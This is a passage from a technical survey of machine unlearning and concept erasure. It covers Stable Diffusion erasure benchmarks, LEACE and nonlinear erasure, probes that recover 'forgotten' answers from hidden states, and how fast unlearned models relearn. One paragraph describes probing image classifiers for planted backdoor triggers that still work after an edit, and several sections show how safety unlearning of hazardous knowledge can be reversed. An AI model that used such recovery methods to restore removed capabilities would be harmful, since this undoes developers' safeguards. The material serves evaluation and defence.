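The theorem assumes that there is a constant L such that, when two activations are a distance d apart, the chances of producing a given concept from them differ by at most Ld, even if one activation comes from the original model and the other from the unlearned one. With κ = 0.81, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.174, the average movement must be at least 4.4.

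The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt in the target's region produced the target with certainty before unlearning and does so with probability at most ε afterwards. Its activation must therefore have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, so they must have moved by at least as much.
3. Averaging over all prompts for other concepts gives κ(1 − ε)/L.

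(A second assumption, that unlearning moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, adds little, because step 1 already derives one.)

Step 1 overstates the starting probability. A prompt belongs to the region if one sampled image contains the target, even if other samples might not. If a prompt produced horses only 30% of the time, its activation would need to move by just (0.3 − ε)/L.

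The evidence for L is also incomplete. Step 1 compares the original model with the unlearned one, but Wang and colleagues tested L by running pairs of prompts through the original model alone. They found that L = 0.174 was large enough for all of the hundreds of pairs they compared.

### Where the proof assumes that similar prompts move together

Step 2 is the important one because activations in the overlap are near the target's region but need not be in it, and step 1 doesn't cover them. The proof covers them "by continuity of the displacement field", which means that unlearning must move similar activations by similar amounts. This assumption rules out any edit that moves the activation of a horse prompt but not the similar activation of a donkey prompt. Even with continuity, a nearby activation might move somewhat less than the target's, so the bound should be slightly weaker than stated.

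Neither of the theorem's two stated assumptions implies continuity. Suppose a system replaces every prompt that would have produced a horse with "an empty field" and passes all other prompts to the original model. The horse prompts now have the activation of "an empty field", which is far from their original activations. Outputs depend on activations exactly as before, so the assumption about L still holds if it held for the original model. The system never draws a horse and leaves the activations of all other prompts unchanged, so it achieves ε = 0 and perfect preservation on those other prompts, whatever the value of κ.

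The assumption about L even guarantees such a system some separation between activations. If one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, their activations must be at least 1/L apart, which is 5.7 for L = 0.174. The two regions overlap only because the definition expands them.

A perfect system would be hard to build, since it would have to recognise that "a jockey at the racetrack" leads to a horse. Still, the example shows that Wang and colleagues go too far in saying that the theorem applies to any unlearning mechanism. It applies to methods that treat similar activations similarly. That condition is plausible for small changes to shared weights, but much less so for a filter on the prompt.

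The same step also treats κ as a share of the other concepts' prompts, but κ is defined as a share of the target's region. These shares can differ greatly. In the experiments, horse has seven close neighbours among the 64 other labels. If all the prompts for those neighbours fell in the overlap and no others did, the overlap would contain 11% of the other concepts' prompts, whereas the estimate of κ for horse is 0.81. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues state the condition this step needs, but a concept with a few close neighbours and many distant ones does not satisfy it.

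Finally, γ measures how far activations move, not how bad the pictures become. The assumption about L ensures that a small movement has only a small effect, but a large movement could also have a small effect. For example, a donkey's activation could move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey.

### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

The trade-off might still exist in practice, despite the proof's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as the targets. In the table, "Erased" is the percentage of images generated from prompts naming the target that the classifier did not label as the target. "Neighbours" is the accuracy on prompts for closely related concepts, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

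| Method | Erased | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 18.0 |

(The paper's summary gives 99.8 for STEREO's erasure, but its figures for the five targets average 98.5.)

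No method averages both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for neighbours. But CPE erases the targets at least as well as STEREO and preserves four times as much of the neighbours, so erasing the targets doesn't require most of the damage that STEREO does.

The next table covers the seven methods with separate results for each target. "Indirect" is the percentage of images that show the target when the prompt only hints at it, as with the jockey. The estimate of κ is 0.89 for dog, 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle.

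| Method | Dog, indirect | Dog, neighbours | Horse, indirect | Horse, neighbours | Castle, indirect | Castle, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0 | 100 | 75.5 | 100 | 9.5 | 100 |
| ESD | 17.5 | 93.5 | 33.5 | 81.1 | 6.5 | 83.0 |
| SalUn | 8.0 | 58.0 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 1.0 | 67.6 |
| EDiff | 23.5 | 80.3 | 31.0 | 76.5 | 2.5 | 87.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.0 | 63.1 | 23.0 | 71.4 | 1.0 | 83.1 |
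| STEREO | 1.0 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| SEOT | 30.0 | 84.2 | 38.5 | 97.1 | 6.5 | 98.2 |
| SAeUron | 18.5 | 4.3 | 39.5 | 82.5 | – | – |

The trade-off is clearest for horse. SEOT kept nearly all of the neighbours but still produced horses for 38.5% of the indirect prompts, while STEREO reduced that to 7.5% but ruined most of the neighbours. Castle was easier. SEOT erased 98% of castles on direct prompts and kept 98.2% of the neighbours, although indirect prompts had rarely produced castles even before erasure. Wang and colleagues later tested four methods on five more targets. Across all ten targets, methods scored both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for neighbours only on castle and snake, which had the lowest estimates of κ.

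The damage STEREO does rises steadily with κ across the first five targets, but the pattern is weaker elsewhere. ESD preserved dog's neighbours better than castle's, though it also erased fewer dogs. On the five additional targets, the average for neighbours fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate for castle also depends on when one measures it. It is 0.27 halfway through generating an image but 0.77 at an earlier step, about the same as cat's.

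A more serious problem is the choice of neighbours. The five for dog are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. Four of the seven for horse (pony, mare, stallion and foal) are horses, and mare alone accounts for 0.78 of the estimated 0.81. Anyone who asked for a model that cannot draw dogs would also want it to be unable to draw labradors. By that standard, STEREO's score of 1.8 on dog's neighbours is close to the right result, and ESD's 93.5 is a failure. The classifier's results don't show this because it gives each image a single label, so a picture of a labrador doesn't count as a dog.

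Some of the damage to other concepts is real, since STEREO also spoiled pictures of donkeys and zebras when it erased horses. But a high κ in these experiments often means that the "other" concepts are part of the target. A fair test of the theorem would need an oracle that recognises a labrador as a dog, and neighbouring concepts that resemble the target without belonging to it.

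## Erasing a concept from internal representations

Concept erasure edits the numbers that a network computes on the way to an answer, so that nobody can predict the concept from them. It aims to control what remains inside the model, which a limit on outputs does not restrict.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is the input's representation at that layer, also called a hidden state. To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the representation alone. The original motive for erasing concepts from representations was mostly fairness. A company that screens job applications, for example, may want representations that don't reveal an applicant's gender.

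Below, X is a representation, A is the concept and Z is the representation after editing. (A no longer stands for a training algorithm.)

### Guardedness

A weak predictor may miss information that a stronger one finds, so a definition of erasure has to name a class of predictors. A representation guards a concept against that class if no predictor in the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores the representation. If 70% of biographies describe men, the best constant guess gives "man" a probability of 0.7 for every biography.

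Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, work out the case of linear predictors, which multiply the representation by a matrix W and add a constant b. X linearly guards A if, for every W, every b and every convex loss ℓ,

E[ℓ(WX + b, A)] ≥ min_c E[ℓ(c, A)].

This class is easy to analyse, and interpretability research suggests that networks store many features in a form that linear probes can read.

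### Equal means and the smallest edit

Linear guardedness holds exactly when all the concept groups have the same mean representation. Replacing every representation with its group's mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss when the loss is convex, because the loss at an average is at most the average loss. If the groups share a mean, the predictor then gives the same output for every input, so the original predictor was no better than a constant one. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant predictor lowers the usual cross-entropy loss.

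An eraser therefore only has to equalise the means. Many edits do so, including one that sets every representation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that moves the representations least, in average squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. For a concept with two groups it is

r(x) = x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s],

where s is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The fraction measures how far x leans towards one group, after allowing for correlations between coordinates, and the edit subtracts that multiple of s.

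Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally likely points. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 regardless of the concept. The second coordinate is the first plus 1 in the "+" group and the first minus 1 in the "−" group.

| Group | Original | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| − | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| + | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
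| − | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the second coordinate has to change. Setting it to zero moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces that coordinate with its best prediction from the first, which reduces the average to 1. Every "+" point now coincides with a "−" point, so the erasure is complete here.

### What still works after a linear edit

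The two groups usually still have different distributions after erasure. Suppose the "+" group consists of (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the "−" group of (−3, −1) and (3, −1). LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero, which puts all four points on a line with both group means at 0. No linear predictor then does better than a constant, but a predictor that squares the first coordinate and predicts "−" when the result exceeds 4 classifies all four points correctly.

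Linear guardedness does not even limit the accuracy of linear rules. Suppose the representation is a single number. All 100 members of one group have the value 0. In the other group, 99 members have the value 1 and one has −99. Both means are 0, so the representation linearly guards the concept. Yet the rule "second group if above 0.5" is right in 199 cases out of 200. A convex loss penalises the extreme case heavily, whereas accuracy counts it as one mistake. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can rank one group above the other even when their means are equal. In the example above, a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first 99% of the time.

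The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the edit, because the group means in new data will differ a little.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using representations from BERT, an early language model. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of women and of men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the mean representations of women and men over all biographies but not within each profession, so the representations of female nurses can still differ from those of male nurses.

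Belrose and colleagues erase a concept from an entire network by applying LEACE at every layer in order, since an edit to one layer changes what later layers compute. They call this procedure concept scrubbing and used it to remove information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from language models. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, offers the same linear guarantee but raised the error to 3.24. The increase in error therefore partly reflects damage from the edit and overstates how much the model relies on the concept.

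### Leaks through a classifier with several labels

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a linear classifier trained on linearly guarded representations can still reveal the concept if it has more than two labels. A representation is ε-guarded if the best predictor of the concept in the chosen class reduces the loss by less than ε compared with the best constant guess, so ε is an upper limit on the information those predictors can extract.

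A classifier with two labels divides the space along a single straight boundary. Guessing the concept from its label is then just another linear rule applied to the representation, so the guess can extract no more than ε. (The proof covers simplified models that can express only two levels of confidence.)

With four labels, this argument fails. Suppose one group occupies the upper-right and lower-left quadrants of a plane and the other occupies the remaining two, arranged symmetrically so that the groups have equal means. If a classifier's labels have the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the label with the highest score identifies the quadrant and therefore the group. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear operation, even though each score is linear in the representation.

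Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on the BERT biographies after erasing gender with RLACE, another linear method. Classifiers with four to eight labels recovered gender almost completely. This is a worst case, because the researchers had trained those labels specifically to reveal gender. Ordinary classifiers for pairs of professions leaked much less. Still, the result undermines earlier work's argument that a language model's output layer, being linear, cannot recover an erased concept, since that layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than a handful of labels.

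### Guarding against nonlinear predictors

One response is to apply a fixed nonlinear transformation and then erase the concept linearly from the transformed features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this protects only against predictors that are linear in those features. For example, if the features include squares, erasure makes the average squares equal across groups, but a predictor that uses fourth powers may still tell the groups apart.

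Blocking every rule requires the representation and the concept to be statistically independent. Akbari and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is high when pairs of examples with similar representations also tend to share the concept. For suitable measures of similarity, the criterion is zero only under independence. Their method trains a series of small networks, each of which slightly lowers this dependence while preserving dependence on information worth keeping. On the biographies, a nonlinear adversary could still separate women from men within a profession after earlier methods, but not after this one. But estimating the criterion from a finite sample can't prove independence.

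Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can block all nonlinear predictors of a concept without destroying other information or knowing in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, so that a probe could not detect it and an eraser could not remove it.

### Perfect erasure

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, leave practical probes aside and define perfect erasure as

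I(Z; A) = 0.

Z and A are then independent, so no predictor of any kind can beat a constant guess. A blank representation meets the condition, so Chowdhury and colleagues work out how much information about X can survive. They assume that:

- the eraser sees the representation but not a separate concept label
- X, Z and A each have finitely many possible values
- each representation belongs to only one concept group
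- there are more possible representations than groups.

Under perfect erasure,

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|A),

where H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A. The proof starts from an identity:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X|A) − I(Z; A|X).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is also zero, because the eraser takes only X as input. That leaves I(Z; X|A), which cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

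For example, eight equally likely inputs carry three bits of information. If a one-bit concept splits them into two groups of four, someone who knows the group still has two bits of uncertainty, so perfect erasure can preserve at most two of the three bits. An eraser can reach that limit by numbering the inputs in each group from 1 to 4 and outputting only the number. The number and the group together identify the input. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains neural networks towards the same arrangement, with a code that is independent of the concept and a decoder that reconstructs the original from the code and the concept.

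An operator who needs more than two bits has to accept some leakage. The erasure funnel describes the smallest leakage I(Z; A) possible when Z must preserve at least u bits about X. It lies between

max(0, u − H(X|A)) and u · I(A; X)/H(X).

To preserve 2.5 bits in the example, the operator must leak at least 0.5 bits and never needs to leak more than 0.83. It leaks exactly 0.5 bits if it outputs the number every time and the group half the time.

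A randomised eraser can always reach the limit. Chowdhury and colleagues say the limit is out of reach unless the groups' distributions are rearrangements of one another, like the two groups of four, but that is true only of deterministic erasers. Suppose the inputs are first names and the concept is gender. Given "Anna", a randomised eraser draws a man's name at random, according to how common each one is, and outputs both names with the woman's first, such as "Anna, Peter". Given "Peter", it draws a woman's name in the same way and outputs the pair in the same order. The pair has the same distribution in both cases, so it reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who also knows the gender can tell which name was the original.

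This trick also shows that the bound implies little about usefulness. Perfect erasure need only remove as many bits as the concept contains, which is very few compared with the information in a long text. But mutual information depends only on which inputs can be told apart, not on whether similar inputs stay similar. By this measure, numbering the inputs in each group at random is as good as any other numbering, even if it gives a female surgeon and a male gardener the same code.

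### The tests on "GPT-4 representations"

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their erasers on representations of online comments from the Jigsaw dataset. The concept to be erased was religion, which had six values: Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other. The representations came from text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers, although the paper describes them as representations from GPT-4, a separate model.

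A neural network extracted less information about religion from these edited representations than from those produced by any of five earlier methods, including LEACE. It could reconstruct the original representations from them about as well as from those produced by the three earlier nonlinear methods. When the researchers trained a model on the edited representations to predict how toxic each comment was, its scores depended less on religion than with the other methods, and its errors grew only slightly.

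The theorem doesn't guarantee zero leakage here, because the researchers had to estimate each group's distribution from samples, which is hard in 3,072 dimensions. The method also applies a different mapping to each group, so erasing religion from a new comment requires first knowing or inferring which group the comment belongs to.

### Properties of an input and knowledge of an answer

In all these examples, the concept is a property of the input. A comment about Islam contains the information that it is about Islam, and the eraser removes that information. Unlearning usually targets information that is not in the input and that the model has to supply from its weights, such as the answer to "Where was this author born?"

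Mutual information is a poor measure of whether a model knows the answers to questions. For a single question with one correct answer, the answer never varies, so its mutual information with any hidden state is zero, however well the model knows it. Across many questions, each question determines its answer, so hidden states that differ from question to question carry full information about the answers, even in an untrained network with random weights. Removing all of this information would require hidden states that reveal nothing about which question the user asked, apart from distinctions that don't affect the answer, and even a retrained reference model would fail that standard.

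Recognising a topic also doesn't imply knowledge of it. A probe could still pick out medical tokens in the models that Rathi and Radford had trained without medical text.

A test of unlearning should use questions the probe was not trained on, and compare how easily the probe can extract the answers from the unlearned model and from a model that never learned them.

### Clean outputs over informative hidden states

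*Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) gives a theorem on how far outputs and hidden states can diverge. A language model's last layer, the decoder, multiplies the final hidden state R by a matrix W to get a score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving R in some direction v raises all scores equally, information stored along v has no effect on the output.

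Let ε measure how far v is from this ideal. It is the smallest number such that all entries of Wv lie within ε of some common value. Let S be the target information, such as the correct answer, and let μ_S be the average position along v of hidden states with that target. The positions also vary randomly around this average, with variance τ². Write C for the context (the prompt and the text so far) and T for the next token. The theorem states that

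I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²) and I(S; T|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

N is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance if μ_S is Gaussian. For a Gaussian μ_S with variance 4, and with τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 0.80 nats of information about the target, while the output contains at most 0.0004 nats.

The lower bound comes from treating the position along v as a signal with added noise. For the upper bound, changing the target changes the token scores by at most ε times the change in μ_S, apart from a shift common to all tokens. If two sets of scores differ by at most η, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is at most η²/2. Averaging this bound over pairs of targets gives ε² Var(μ_S).

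However, the theorem's assumptions do not fit a real language model. The theorem requires noise that is independent of the context, but in the paper's set-up the model computes R from the context alone, so R can't contain such noise. The upper bound also fails to measure suppression. Because the model sees only the context, its output is independent of the reference answer once the context is given, so I(S; T|C) is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. And if there are only finitely many possible answers, μ_S takes finitely many values, so its entropy power is zero and the lower bound guarantees nothing.

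Comparing a model's outputs with those of a retrained model cannot establish that information has left the hidden states, however many prompts one tries. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a construction that can start from any model, including the retrained reference model. The construction adds all of the original model's hidden features to one of the starting model's layers and connects them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay exactly the same for every input, but a probe on that layer can recover whatever it could recover from the original model.

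### What probes recover from unlearned language models

The construction shows only that a gap is possible. To test whether unlearning methods produce one, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of several unlearned models. They trained each decoder to generate the answers to 80% of the forget set's questions from the hidden states at its layer, then tested it on the remaining 20%. This test is harder than multiple choice because the decoder has to produce the answer itself.

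The experiments used TOFU's fictitious authors, a set of BBC news articles and questions about hazardous biology. On TOFU, almost all methods leaked more from hidden states than from outputs. On the news articles, several models had almost stopped reproducing text word for word, but the new decoders that read hidden states recovered a substantial amount of it from many layers. For example, the correct answer to a question about Elton John's stag party was 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder reading its layer 28 answered 2005.

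In earlier tests with linear probes and multiple-choice questions, RMU seemed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, but the generating decoders recovered a good deal of it from the model's hidden states. They also recovered such knowledge from models unlearned with gradient-based methods whose outputs scored almost zero for hazardous content.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original model, but they don't report probing a model that never trained on the forget set. This is a serious omission, because a decoder can learn answers during its own training. For the small Llama model used on TOFU, the decoder has about 260 million weights and trained on 320 questions about 20 authors. If the split was random, it trained on roughly 16 questions about each author and was tested on the other four. The group could have run this control, since their earlier study of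 repeated sampling included a TOFU model retrained without the forget set. Until someone probes such a model in the same way, we can't tell how much of the recovered information remained after unlearning and how much the decoder learned or guessed.

### Probes with a retrained control

An experiment on image classifiers by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how much the control can matter. They planted three kinds of trigger in the training images, each of which made a network misclassify any image containing it, then edited the last layer so that the triggers rarely worked. A probe on the features entering that layer still recovered the effect of the triggers in 94%, 100% and 73% of cases. In a network that had never seen the triggers, the figures were 1.5%, 58% and 2.4%. The second trigger, a faint noise pattern blended into the image, appears to leak the most, but the probe gets over half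 of that result even when the network has no backdoor.

The same researchers made a small network forget the handwritten digit 3 with 14 different methods, and compared the results with five networks retrained without that digit. Almost every method reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, including one that only deleted the output for "3" and left every hidden layer unchanged. A new output layer could learn the digit more easily from networks edited with gradient-based methods than from the retrained networks. Edits that removed directions from a layer, as LEACE does, left less information about the digit in that layer than retraining did. However, a probe on the next layer could detect the digit again, and the share of variance it explained rose from 0.014 to 0.46. No approximate method matched the retrained networks on every probe.

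*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also uses a population of retrained models as its reference and finds the same mismatch across several datasets and network designs. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) notes that even a retrained network has general features that help separate a class it has never seen. The right target for a probe is therefore seldom zero.

The "logit lens" examines a language model's hidden states without training a probe, which could learn the answers itself. It passes an intermediate hidden state straight through the model's own output layer. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare edits at different depths. After an edit at layer 30, recall of the forget set inside the model stayed close to its earlier level. After edits at layers 9 and 16, it fell to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi, with little loss on the retain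 set. This is good evidence that the depth of an edit matters, although the logit lens can miss information stored in a form that the output layer doesn't decode.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the hidden states directly and finds that unlearning barely changed them in the first two thirds of the layers. The paper concludes that the knowledge remains largely intact there. That conclusion doesn't follow without a control, because learning the facts may have barely changed those layers either, leaving little for unlearning to undo.

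### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called PARS, which trains decoders on several hidden layers to recover the forget set while training the model to make those decoders fail. The paper's introduction reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but its results table shows only partial forgetting. The share of answers that implied the correct one fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, compared with 18.6% for NPO. With 64 attempts per question, leakage fell only from 84.3% to 73.7%.

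PARS may also suppress the forget set too strongly. The researchers used each model to score how natural the forget set's text was, with lower scores meaning less natural. The score was −1.8 for the original model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other unlearning methods, and −104.6 for PARS. A model never trained on the text would be unlikely to score it that low, so an observer could probably use the score to work out what the operator had tried to remove.

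## Forgetting measured by what an adversary can recover

A model can stop showing any sign of a concept and still relearn it much faster than a model that never learned it. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Some definitions therefore measure forgetting by what an observer with specified access and resources could recover or detect.

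### Recovery cost

Nobody can make a concept unrecoverable, since someone with enough data can teach it to any capable model, including one that has never come across it. A definition can only require recovery to cost as much as teaching the retrained reference model. Let cost(M) be the least data or computation that brings a model M to a chosen level of skill with the concept. With C as the full concept set, the requirement is

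cost(U(A(D), F, D)) ≥ cost(A(D∖C)).

This condition compares a single number, so it is weaker than requiring the whole distribution of models to match, but it is also easier to test. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues approximate the right-hand side for dangerous biology, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text.

The effort needed to recover forgotten content depends on what data the adversary has. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) considers an adversary who trains the model only on harmless data that contain none of the target examples. Unlearned models tend to regain the target this way, whereas a model retrained without the target examples ideally would not.

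### Relearning delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, express recovery cost as an area under a learning curve. Let E(t) be the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning it, and E* the error of a model fully trained on the forget set. The relearning convergence delay is

RCD = ∫₀^∞ [E(t) − E*] dt.

In practice one adds up the differences over a fixed number of steps.

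Suppose a retrained model and an unlearned model both start with a loss 0.8 above the floor E*. Each step of relearning removes a tenth of the retrained model's remaining excess loss and half of the unlearned model's. The last column shows a second unlearned model, whose excess loss also halves at each step but starts much higher because the operator raised it with gradient ascent.

| | Retrained | Unlearned | Unlearned, higher start |
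|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss at the start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| After 1 step | 0.72 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| After 5 steps | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| After 10 steps | 0.28 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Delay (sum over all steps) | 8.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps until the excess is at most 0.1 | 20 | 3 | 6 |

The first two models start equally bad, but their delays differ by a factor of five. The third has the same delay as the retrained model, but an adversary needs only 6 steps instead of 20 to make it useful. The delay combines how far the model starts from the floor with how slowly it gets there, so an operator can increase the delay just by raising the starting loss. The number of steps to a fixed level is a safer measure. Tran and Woo also aim to maximise the delay, whereas comparing with a retrained model only requires matching it.

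Their main theorem concerns relearning by gradient descent:

0 ≤ RCD ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) · (L₀ − L*).

Here L₀ − L* is the excess loss at the start, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at that point. Their ratio λ₁/λ_d, the condition number, is high when the loss forms a long, narrow valley, which gradient descent crosses slowly. The proof shows that each step removes at least a fraction λ_d/λ₁ of the excess loss, then sums what remains. It assumes that the loss is convex, training always reaches the optimum, and the condition number never rises during training.

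The theorem assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, but it would be of limited use even if they did. It gives an upper bound on the effort needed for relearning, while a defender wants a lower bound. The proof also treats the loss as exactly quadratic. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its condition number is the same for every unlearned model.

In a second theorem, the error from stopping after K steps shrinks like e^(−K), but in the proof the exponent is −K divided by the largest possible condition number. If that number is 1,000, stopping after 500 steps can leave out up to 61% of the upper bound.

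Tran and Woo's method adds random noise to the weights to lengthen the delay. On Stable Diffusion, it shortened the delay instead, from 538 to 524 when added to ESD and from 530 to 525 when added to SalUn. The noise also reduced the share of test prompts that produced nudity, from 0.413 to 0.224 with ESD and from 0.500 to 0.272 with SalUn, so the generators that produced less nudity were slightly easier to retrain. The differences in delay are small, and without a figure for a generator that never learned nudity, we can't tell whether 524 is high or low. The experiment does show that the measure can be applied to a concept, using examples of nudity in place of a list of deleted training images.

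### Accuracy that collapses and comes back

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief relearning restores performance on the forget set to about its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. An operator wants forgetting that is irreversible and not catastrophic.

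The researchers had Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in a sequence of 100 requests. They then briefly fine-tuned it on everything it had unlearned. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
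|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

The models in the third and fourth rows both had an accuracy of about zero after unlearning, but one recovered completely and the other hardly at all, so accuracy alone could not have predicted recovery. A measure of how far the hidden states had moved from the original model's was a better predictor. For gradient ascent, it was about 12 at the middle learning rate, where the model recovered, and 133 at the highest, where it didn't. Adversarial prompts did not restore the collapsed models, so a test that only varies the prompt can miss what further training brings back.

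The recovery on the forget set does not by itself show that the knowledge survived the collapse. The model relearned from the forget set itself, and a model that had never seen those texts would presumably have improved too. Xu and colleagues' definition compares the relearned model with the original one and includes no retrained control, so even a perfectly retrained model might count as having forgotten "reversibly". The retain set gives better evidence. In the second row, accuracy on it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% although the relearning data contained none of it, so that knowledge must have largely survived.

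Xu and colleagues found one case that seemed irreversible without being catastrophic. They unlearned with WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights, then relearned with unrelated data. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%. But this test was easier to pass because the adversary did not have the forget set. Retain-set accuracy also fell by 14 percentage points, which many operators would consider serious damage.

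### Matching an ideal model's outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) include a retrained control in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and chose Korean as the capability to remove. The control, their ideal model, had the same design but was trained only on the English.

They then trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same ideal model.

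Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the best result for the adversary. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the ideal model learned it, while the network that had started from random weights learned it at about the ideal model's rate. The two copies had the same teacher and almost the same outputs, so the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept. A second experiment, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

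This is the clearest evidence that matching outputs and making information hard to recover are separate goals. The previous section's construction showed that a model can retain information without any change in its outputs. Here, ordinary training left such information in the model unintentionally, and an adversary could use it.

A developer who already had an ideal model would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with teachers produced by three ordinary unlearning methods. They trained a new network to copy each teacher, a process called distillation that developers already use to make smaller, cheaper models. The copies relearned substantially more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the ideal model.

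Distillation works because the new network learns only what appears in the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire the knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Distillation therefore can't remove knowledge that the unlearning method failed to suppress. In the arithmetic test, accuracy on multiplication and division was 6.8% after RMU and 1.3% after MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards uniform guesses. The network distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model. RMU had also damaged addition and subtraction more, and Lee and colleagues suspect that a poor teacher limits what distillation can achieve.

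Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the unlearned weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a set of random weights, α controls how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computation, with labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

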